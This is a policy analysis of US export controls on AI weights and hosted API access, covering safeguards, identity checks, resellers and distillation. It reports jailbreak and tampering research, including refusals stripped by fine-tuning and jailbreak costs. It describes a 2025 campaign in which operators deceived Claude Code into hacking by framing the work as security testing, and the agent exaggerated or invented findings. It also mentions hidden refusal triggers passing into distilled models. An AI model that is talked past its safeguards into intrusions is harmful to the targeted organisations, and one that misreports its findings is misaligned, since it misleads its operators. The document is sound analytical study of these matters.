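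The rule expressly addressed remote use in its conditions for overseas data-centre operators seeking general approval to receive advanced chips. Providing API access to AI models, or computing capacity for inference, was "not prohibited". BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The passage applied to approved operators, so it was not a general ruling that API access is never an export. But it leaves little doubt that BIS meant to allow API access from the United States too, since there would have been no point in letting a data centre in Poland offer a service that was illegal from Virginia.

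The same operators, however, needed permission to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a company based outside the United States and the 18 favoured places. BIS restricted this service because the company could end up with a copy of the weights. It separately warned cloud providers that helping such a company train a covered model created a substantial risk of an illegal export, because the customer might take the finished weights abroad.

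The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left APIs open, although its reasons for the rule partly apply to them too. In the preamble, BIS warned that an advanced model could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons by giving them protocols and troubleshooting advice. A hosted model could give the same advice, although its developer can try to block such requests and watch for people who make them.

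### Foreign employees who can see the weights

Under the deemed-export rule, letting a Chinese researcher in San Francisco inspect or copy controlled weights would count as exporting them to China. Leading AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so applying the rule strictly would have been very disruptive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security largely avoided the problem in 2025 by exempting permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured places from the deemed-export requirement for weights. The Chinese researcher could then have worked on the weights without a licence if she was a permanent employee. The exemption did not cover visiting researchers or employees of an American subsidiary whose parent company was based in, say, India or China.

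Companies would have had to separate employees who could access the weight file from those who only used the model. An employee who types questions into an internal chat window does not learn the weights' values, so this use would not normally release the weights to her. It might release other controlled information if the model's answer contained any.

### Answers as exports

Both the EAR and the ITAR control some information because of what people can do with it. Under the ITAR, "technical data" includes information needed to design, produce or operate a weapon or other defence article, regardless of who or what wrote the information. The Law Reform Institute argued in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (Just Security) that a detailed design for a missile guidance system is therefore controlled even when an AI model produced it. Encryption did not raise this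 issue, because an encrypted message contains only what its sender put into it.

The institute tested whether models could produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which items fall under the ITAR. They questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of defence articles on the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that the testers thought was probably controlled in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined adversary might have got more.

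The institute described the test as a proof of concept, not a full measurement of what the models could do. Nobody built anything from the answers to find out whether they were correct. This is a serious gap, because a plausible but wrong design would help no one and probably would not count as information needed to build a weapon. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid showing people how to get around the rules. This was sensible, but it makes it hard for outside experts to check the judgement that the answers were controlled.

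Models learn largely from public text, and both sets of regulations exempt public information, but the institute gave several reasons why the exemptions may not cover a model's answers. A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce something that nobody has published. The ITAR's exemption is limited to particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and certain university research, so text from an ordinary website may not qualify. And a private answer to one user is not a publication. The point about combining facts is the most persuasive, but it makes the rule hard to apply, because someone would have to search the existing literature to know whether an answer was new.

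If a model's answer counts as an export, someone must be the exporter. The institute considered the developer the most defensible choice, at least when the developer runs the model itself, because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil penalties for export violations do not require proof of fault, so a developer could be liable even if a user got the answer by circumventing the safeguards.

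This seems to conflict with the 2009 opinion in which BIS declined to treat a cloud provider as the exporter of its customers' results. But that provider supplied only computing capacity and could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the model that writes the answer. BIS also said in that opinion that non-public instructions from the provider to its customers were subject to the EAR, and a developer's opponents could argue that a model's technical advice is closer to those instructions than to a customer's own data. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs when the institute wrote.

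### Sorting answers in real time

Even if the institute is right about the law, a developer could not easily obey it. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, but a popular model answers a huge number of questions every day, each within seconds.

The developer would also need to know who was asking and where they were. A company may be free to send information to a Canadian in Canada, but need a licence to show the same information to a South African in the United States and have no lawful way to send it to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality, disguise their location, and hide the purpose of a question, for example by presenting part of a weapon design as an ordinary coding problem. According to the institute, researchers have found that professional testers can get past models' safety defences more than 70 per cent of the time.

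A developer could instead refuse every question even loosely related to a controlled subject. But the EAR and ITAR cover large parts of aerospace, computing and advanced manufacturing, so the developer would turn away many students, engineers and scientists with legitimate questions. Foreign users could also switch to Chinese models without comparable restrictions.

Use inside the company is easier to manage because a developer knows who its employees are and can record what they ask. The institute recommended technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use to keep controlled information from staff who lack authorisation. For public services, it wanted the government to focus on the most sensitive technologies and accept that no filter will catch everything.

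The older rule on knowingly helping with weapons avoids some of these difficulties, because a developer needs a licence only if it knows that its service will directly assist one of the listed weapons activities. The developer does not have to classify each answer or decide whether an export has taken place, which makes the rule workable for a service with many users. However, the rule does not stop a user whose purpose the developer has no reason to suspect.

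## What do the weights give a foreign user that remote access does not?

A foreign user with remote access can ask a model almost any question that someone with the weights can. But the provider decides which requests the model will answer, can read what users send, and can end the service.

| Power | With the weights | Through remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and run agents | Yes, given enough computing power | Yes, within the provider's limits |
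| Fine-tune the model | Yes, on any data | Partly, if the provider offers it and accepts the data |
| Run it on a closed network | Yes | Partly, on machines the provider supplies |
| Keep prompts from the provider | Yes | No, beyond the provider's promises |
| Copy it onward | Yes | No, although distillation can copy some abilities |
| Keep it after a cut-off | Yes | No |
| Study its internals | Yes | Partly, if the provider runs the tests |
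| Remove its safeguards | Yes, in every model that researchers have systematically tested | No, although some users get past them |

### What a provider can offer instead of a copy

For ordinary work, a remote user misses little by not having the weights. They can still use an agent, which is a program that uses a model to work through a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The agent can run on the user's own computer and send each step to a hosted model.

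With remote access, the provider can still hold back some of the model's ability. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with that model's weights, reports how rival hosted models did on 80 programming tasks, some about cybersecurity. A cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked ten tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and "fell back" on 13 more, which apparently means that a less capable service handled them. Someone with the weights of either model could have run it without such filters.

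Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in its own style. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes how some providers sell this as a service. The customer uploads sample requests with good answers. The provider's software scans them and rejects the set if too much of it looks harmful. Otherwise the provider trains and hosts a customised version, and the customer never receives the new weights.

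A provider can stop offering fine-tuning through remote access. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Google Cloud still offers fine-tuning for some of its Gemini models.

Armed forces often keep secret files on networks with no outside connection, where they cannot use an API. Google sells a partial substitute for holding the weights. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a disconnected ("air-gapped") version of Google's cloud for classified work at a training and analysis centre, according to Google Cloud (2025). Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, announced new ways to run Gemini on the same product line, whose disconnected version uses hardware that Google supplies. Running Gemini without a connection requires the weights to be on the customer's site, so sending them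 there would presumably be an export under a control on weights, even if the customer could not extract the file.

People who run a model on their own machines don't have to show anyone their prompts. A remote user has to send them to a server whose operator can read them, as the engineer in Stockholm would have had to do with her design. Special hardware could in principle prevent this by decrypting the text only inside the chip. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wanted hardware of this kind to protect weights, but found that commercial chips fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks.

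Having the weights lets a foreign user give copies to others, which remote access does not. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to applicants who had agreed to its terms, and the weights soon appeared on public file-sharing sites. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses this leak to argue that developers should plan for their weights to become generally available.

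Someone who has downloaded the weights of a model such as Kimi K3 can run it for as long as they have the machines, while a remote user loses access when the provider withdraws the model. Providers do this routinely. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and customers' fine-tuned versions of a model shut down on the same day as the original. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for a model like this, and in some cases lets customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using it. A government order can end access much faster, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

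The weights also let researchers watch what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Attackers may benefit too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that flaws they find in an open-weight model sometimes exist in similar closed ones. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) suggested that outside researchers could study a closed model without receiving its weights by sending the developer a testing program. The developer would run it on the model and return the results.

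### Structured access

That suggestion was part of a broader case for hosting models. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made this case while AI developers were debating which of their models and methods to publish. He thought the debate overlooked the fact that software is both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect a file of weights, but they can also use it on the right computer. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building. He called this "structured access".

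He thinks publishing only part of the information works much less well, because users then have either too little to use the model or enough to use it for anything. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, in which case they could use it without restriction. A developer who publishes also cannot take the information back after discovering a danger.

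The developer of a hosted model can vet users, limit how many requests they send, watch for misuse and change the rules later. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-3, its leading language model at the time. It generally allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that print DNA for customers and have to screen each order in case somebody is trying to make a biological weapon.

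Rules on how a model may be used achieve little if users can alter the model or build their own version. Shevlane therefore wanted developers to control modification and reproduction as well as use, and keeping the weights helps them do this. The January 2025 control similarly restricted the weights file but left the API open. Shevlane also considered models that run on the user's machine but resist tampering, for example because the weights work only with a secret key. He called this an "uphill struggle". Server Gated Crypto had a similar weakness in the 1990s, since the strong encryption was already on the user's disk and Fortify could unlock it.

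Structured access gives the provider a lot of power, and foreign users have little say in how the provider uses it. Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most countries cannot train or host the best models, so restricting weights deepens their dependence on foreign companies and may push users towards services with less oversight. Shevlane had anticipated part of this objection, replying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that handing out copies gives each user freedom but gives nobody a say in how others use the technology. That is a fair answer for citizens of the provider's country, but it is less reassuring for foreigners, who would be subject to another government's rules.

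### Do the safeguards hold?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A provider can also add filters that check what users send and what the model returns, and can ban people who keep making such requests. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters, leaving only the training, which has proved easy to undo.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran the most systematic test of tampering so far. They took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They tried nine ways of altering each model, with 40 settings for each. They scored each altered model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. To exclude attacks that broke the model, they counted only versions that lost no more than 10 per cent of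 their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Every model, including all five hardened ones, had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. The score measures how the replies read, not whether anyone could carry out the instructions, and an 8-billion-parameter model is far smaller than Kimi K3. But nothing in the result suggests that refusals would be harder to remove from a larger model, which would also know more.

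Defences against hostile retraining may improve, although their inventors have tended to overrate them. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on new defences often report that the defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while the best defence that outsiders have tested lasted several hundred. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also concludes that the available defences typically fail. Developers seldom publish their own tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to retrain it for harm before release.

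Safeguards generally hold up better on hosted models, but people get past those too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) summarised tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The testers eventually succeeded against every system, though for some the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

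For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, sent several hundred thousand prompts to four hosted models. They were looking for "universal jailbreaks", reusable tricks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattack. They then estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one.

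| Hosted model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for cyberattack alone |

The estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the two strongest models may be less secure than they look.

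The least secure of these hosted models was thus at least 240 times easier to break than the two most secure. Hosting lets a provider build strong safeguards, but some providers have not done so. A control on weights would treat all four companies alike, although a foreign attacker would gain much more from the weights of Claude Fable 5 than from those of Grok 4.5, because Claude Fable 5's safeguards are hard to get past remotely.

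Users can also weaken a hosted model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service. Gomes recounts a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than 20 cents. The provider can respond by screening the training data more strictly or closing the service, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither.

All of this assumes that the weights stay on the provider's server. Thiergart and colleagues designed their security standard to stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in isolated systems, physically limit how fast data can leave, and cut the network off from the outside world. They hope AI companies could reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is mainly meant for companies that use their models internally to automate AI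 research. A model on such a network could not serve customers over the internet, so a company that sells API access has to accept a greater risk of theft.

### What it takes to run a copy

Anyone who buys or steals the weights still needs hardware to run them. A model answers at a useful speed only if all its weights are in the fast memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), and 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 1.4 terabytes.

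SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gives the memory of two recent Nvidia accelerators as 192 gigabytes (GB200) and 288 gigabytes (GB300). Dividing the size of the file by these figures and rounding up gives the smallest number of accelerators that could hold each model:

| Model | Size in gigabytes | Accelerators with 192 GB | Accelerators with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 | 6 | 4 |
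| 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 1,400 | 8 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,561 | 9 | 6 |

The third row uses the size that Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, measured when it downloaded Kimi K3. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, presumably because parts of the model are stored more precisely than the rest. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or part of a word), but which ones it uses varies from token to token, so the accelerators have to hold them all.

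In practice the model needs more than this minimum. The accelerators also have to store the text that each user's session has built up, and engineers usually split a model across groups of 8, 16 or 32. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" on one machine with eight B300s, the newer generation. The model needs at least 16 accelerators of the previous generation, because eight with 192 gigabytes each hold 1,536 gigabytes, just short of the file's size. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* recommends 32 of the still older H200. Hyperstack got the model running on 32 even older H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

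The cost per answer can still be very low. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that running the model cost between 8 and 26 cents per million tokens in August 2026, depending on the accelerator. The firm measured this on programming work by agents, at 50 tokens a second for each user.

Those prices apply to a machine with many users. SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second per B300 accelerator, at 10 cents per million tokens. Eight accelerators would process about 175 million tokens an hour for about $17.50. A lone user who needed only a million tokens in that hour would still pay the full $17.50, or 175 times as much per token. A remote user shares the machine with others and can stop paying at any time.

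PGP users in the 1990s had no such costs, because they needed only a home computer and one floppy disk. Kimi K3's weights would fill about a million floppy disks.

Stolen or exported weights are useful only to someone with the computing power to run them, while remote access supplies both the model and the computing power. For many foreign users, an API is therefore more useful than a copy of the weights. Gomes cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that the big public cloud companies had data centres in only 39 countries and offered AI accelerators in 30 of them. A small company elsewhere could do little with a 1.5-terabyte file of weights unless it rented machines abroad.

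Governments and large companies can easily afford eight or even 32 accelerators, and they are also the users most likely to want a closed network and secret prompts. Henderson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that limits on chip exports may hinder the training of new models but do much less to stop people running finished ones. By then, hobbyists were running versions of Llama with several billion parameters on laptops. Computing power matters more when someone with a copy wants to run thousands of agents at once, because each machine can run only a limited number.

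## Can a provider tell who is using its model from abroad?

A provider can refuse a foreign customer, filter a model's answers or close an account, but first it has to recognise the customer as someone it wants to keep out. It can check the network address a request comes from, the payment card, an identity document, a company's registration and ownership, and how the account is used. Providers can observe account use well, and they can check location and payment easily but not reliably. They have trouble finding out who ultimately owns a business customer, and they seldom ask about nationality.

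### Location and payment

Every request arrives with an IP address, a number that identifies the sender's connection. Commercial databases match these numbers to countries, so a provider can check which country each request comes from without asking the customer.

However, the IP address belongs to the machine that contacted the provider, and the user may be somewhere else. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through another computer, often in another country. Many companies use one for ordinary security, so a provider that refused all VPN traffic would lose legitimate customers. The mismatch can also arise without deception. In September 2025 Google warned users of Colab, its service for running code on rented machines, that its regional check used the machine's location, not the user's.

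Products built on a model create a similar problem. If a firm in Berlin runs a translation website using Claude, Anthropic receives every request from the firm's server, whoever is typing. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* therefore make the firm responsible. The firm's users have to comply with Anthropic's policy on supported regions, and the firm may not provide access to people or countries if US law forbids it. Anthropic can ask the firm to verify its identity and how it uses the service, but it depends on the firm to check the users.

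Location checks also block people who are entitled to use the service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may see an error at home after using their device in an unsupported country, and advises them to clear their browser's cache and cookies.

A payment card is harder to change than an IP address, because a bank has usually checked the holder's identity. OpenAI blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside its supported countries, and Anthropic has told customers that their billing address must match the payment method's country. But a card identifies only the payer, who may be an employer paying for staff in another country or a reseller paying for all of its customers.

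### Identity documents and nationality

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to photograph a government identity document and take a live selfie. According to TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026), users might be asked when they tried to use certain advanced features or during a routine check. The article called the change a heavy blow to users in China. Anthropic revised its privacy policy to cover such checks from 8 July. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026), the revision applied to personal plans but not to business subscriptions.

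Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries as acceptable, but not photocopies or digital documents. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Organisations must give their legal name, address and business registration number, and their representative must also show a document.

These checks make a false account harder to open, because it needs a real person whose face matches a real document. They do not prove that the same person will be using the account a week later. They also often don't show nationality, since a driving licence usually doesn't state it.

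The companies have had little reason to collect users' nationality, because their ordinary rules do not depend on it. Under Anthropic's regional policy, for example, a Chinese student may use Claude in Munich, but a German visitor may not use it in Shanghai. The companies also have privacy reasons not to collect it, since European law requires them to collect no more personal data than they need, and Anthropic promises to ask for the minimum required to verify identity.

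Checking passports would not be enough to tell a provider which users are foreign under US export law, because the Export Administration Regulations do not treat lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. Under these rules, a Chinese citizen with a green card is treated the same as an American. The provider would have to ask every user, including Americans, about their citizenship, and ask non-citizens about their immigration status. No company can gather all this in a few days. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when the government restricted foreigners' access in June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones.

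### Company rules on China

The three leading American providers all keep ordinary users in mainland China out, but they differ on Hong Kong and on Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

| Customer | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in mainland China | No | Not through the Gemini API | No |
| A person in Hong Kong | No | Yes for the Gemini app, but not through the Gemini API | No |
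| A Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Sometimes | Yes, subject to usage rules | No |

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it supports. Anyone who uses or offers its services outside those countries risks losing their account. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access from Hong Kong, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

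Google's regional restrictions depend on the product. In June 2026, Google listed Singapore and Taiwan among the places where developers could use the Gemini API, but not mainland China or Hong Kong. It advised developers in unlisted places to try Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. In March, it had announced that it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong (Caixin Global, *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong*, 2026).

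On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Anthropic does not sell. This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic added the rule because, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Chinese companies were getting round its regional limits through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It also worried that Chinese law could compel those companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated.

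This rule can be hard to apply. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 80 per cent of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives 48 per cent, just under the threshold, yet the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. The general ban on Chinese control would presumably cover this case. But Anthropic would have to know about both shareholdings to spot it, and the firm's registration number proves only that the firm exists.

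An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company's rule against sales to Chinese-owned firms would cost it revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic could hardly have made that estimate without identifying at least its larger Chinese-owned customers.

Anthropic did not find every company that broke its rule. On 2 July 2026, ten months after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude. The payments company Ant had given employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore business, according to Investing.com's summary, *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Others had used VPNs or gone through cloud providers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens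 Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says that Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rule.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google had been supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies. The Pentagon has put all three parent companies on its "1260H" list of businesses it accuses of links to the Chinese military.

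Both American companies confirmed the sales, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. OpenAI said it blocked direct access from mainland China but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. Google said it offered its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong under rules that forbid distillation, and conceded that geographic limits do little to stop a determined user.

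OpenAI had already suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users in June because it suspected distillation. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the newspaper contacted it. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond. Alibaba has asked a US court to take it off the Pentagon's list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

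The sales were legal. The 1260H list restricts what the Defense Department may buy, and the Atlantic Council explains that export law did not stop a listed Chinese company from accessing AI services through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Better identity checks would have made no difference here. The subsidiaries really were in Singapore, and OpenAI's reply suggests that it knew Chinese companies owned some of its customers and had decided to serve them. Anthropic, by contrast, had forbidden Ant's use of Claude but failed to prevent it. To keep Chinese companies away from American models, a government would therefore need to write an ownership rule and get providers to enforce it better than Anthropic enforced its own.

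The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares the problem with spyware. After dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, makers set up subsidiaries in countries with looser rules, as the Israeli company QuaDream did to reach the European market. The Council wants AI resellers and business customers to disclose their ultimate owners, and wants the government to track restricted companies and the people behind them.

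The comparison is useful on ownership, but it leaves out an advantage the US government has with AI. Spyware makers could move out of a government's reach, whereas in the Singapore case only the buyers had moved. OpenAI and Google are still American companies, so the US government can tell them which customers to refuse.

### Resold access

Resellers are a harder problem because the provider may never see the real customer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured part of this trade by looking at which services AI researchers use. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that use the seller's own account or credits to sell access to well-known models in restricted regions, without disclosing how requests reach the developer.

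The team began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 AI conferences, all with public code. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of the 92 called at least one shadow API. The team then searched for the same services in other published code and eventually found 17 shadow APIs, used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the authors worked at institutions in regions such as China, where the American companies restrict access.

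When a shadow API passes a user's request to the developer, the developer can check only the reseller's location, payment and identity, rather than the user's. The resellers are also hard to trace. Individuals who did not give verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

Customers could not be sure which model they were buying either. The researchers tested eight models at each of three services and compared their answers with those of the official versions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers failed a test meant to identify the model by its characteristic responses. On a set of medical examination questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the three services. Such tests do not prove that a seller substituted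 another model, but substitution would explain many of the results. Some apparent Chinese access to American models may therefore be access to cheaper models sold under American names.

Nobody can estimate the size of the whole market from these figures, because Zhang and colleagues could count only researchers who had published their code, and companies that buy resold access have no reason to publish theirs. But if 21 of 92 academic projects used such services, the practice was not limited to a few unusual cases.

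### The espionage campaign of 2025

How someone uses an account may reveal more about them than the documents they supplied to open it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude Code, its hosted programming agent, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

In Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the operators built software to direct the agent and deceived the model into treating the job as defensive security testing. The agent then surveyed the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and other credentials, moved from one machine to another, sorted the stolen data, and documented its work. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

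The campaign had about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The tools were mostly unsophisticated open-source programs, so the agent's main contribution was doing a lot of work quickly. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims by hand.

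The group got a serious capability from a service that Anthropic did not offer in China, without having the model's weights. Neither the regional restriction nor the checks on new accounts kept it out.

Because Anthropic hosted the model, however, it could see what the group was doing. It detected the campaign in September 2025 and, by its own account, spent about ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had been running its own copy of the weights.

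By the time the group was detected, it had already broken into some organisations. Nobody can tell how typical the case is, because the public hears only about campaigns that a provider notices and chooses to disclose. A more patient group could spread its work over more accounts or make each request look more ordinary.

### Download forms in the 1990s

American distributors of encryption software had to screen strangers over the internet too. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave away PGP through a site that asked visitors to declare they were eligible, including by citizenship or residence. When Netscape began offering its 128-bit domestic browser for download in 1996, it asked for a name, an address and a declaration of citizenship. From the end of that year, the government expected distributors to check location, and that check had the same weakness as an IP check today.

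A foreigner who lied on one of these forms had to succeed only once, because the distributor could not recall the copy. Someone who lies to open an account with an AI provider has to keep up the deception, because every request gives the provider another chance to notice an odd location, a suspicious payment or a pattern of misuse. The provider can close the account at any time, which also cuts off anyone the owner shared it with. Because the provider hosts the model, weak identity checks matter much less to it than they did to a distributor of encryption software.

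Closing an account does not take back the answers the user has already received, and the user can try to open another. Someone with enough money can keep replacing accounts. Anthropic told the US Senate in June 2026 that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation.

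## Can remote access be used to build a rival model?

A developer that has saved enough of a hosted model's answers can train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. The hosted model is called the teacher and the developer's model is called the student.

The developer writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It throws out the poor replies and trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights until it gives similar replies to similar prompts. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, testified to the US Senate that distillation is attractive because it automatically produces high-quality training data, and the amount of such data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes (Toner, 2026).

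Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and they also use models that others have published. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained small Qwen and Llama models on the reasoning of its own R1 model. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distilling a competitor's hosted model in breach of its terms of service.

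### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2015, a student model learns from a teacher model's whole list of probabilities.

Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that only three words could follow.

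| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability before training |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% |
| Sydney | 8% | 40% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% |

Write p(i) for the teacher's probability of word i and q(i) for the student's. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

where Σ means adding up over all the words. The loss is zero when the two lists agree. Here it is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. Training changes the student's weights in the direction that reduces L, and then does the same for the next word.

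Hinton's team also flattened both lists first, by dividing the raw scores behind the probabilities by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 90, 8 and 2 per cent become about 69, 21 and 10. This gives the unlikely words more weight in the student's training, which is useful because their probabilities contain information too. In this example, they reflect that people are more likely to confuse Canberra with Sydney than with Melbourne.

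Anyone who has the weights can calculate the full list. The customer of a hosted model generally sees only the text, and *DistillGuard* (2026) treats this as the main difference between distillation through an API and the original method. The developer then has to use the ordinary loss for training on text:

L = −log q(the word the teacher wrote)

If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training raises the student's probability for Canberra but gives it no information about how the teacher ranked the other two. Averaged over enough samples, this loss is smallest for the same student as the first loss, so in principle the developer could ask the same question thousands of times and count the replies. That doesn't work for long answers, because their wording diverges after a few words. The student is therefore trained on only one or a few of the ways the teacher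 might work through each problem.

### What passes through text

A student model can still learn a good deal from a teacher model's text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* reports training teachers on the questions in standard tests, then distilling them into students using unrelated material. Even so, the students learned some of the knowledge associated with the tests. Teachers were also given a hidden habit of refusing whenever a particular trigger appeared. Students picked up that habit only weakly from text, but substantially more from the teachers' output probabilities.

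A likely reason is that text shows only the behaviour that the prompts bring out. The same may apply to a teacher's ordinary refusals. If the developer never prompts the teacher for anything dangerous, the student's training data contains no refusals, which would support Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Neither form of distillation copies the weights. The student model has its own design and size, and a small student cannot learn to do everything a large teacher model can. Narrow abilities are the easiest to copy. According to *DistillGuard*, Krishna and colleagues showed in 2020 that querying a model built to classify texts or answer questions was enough to nearly match it.

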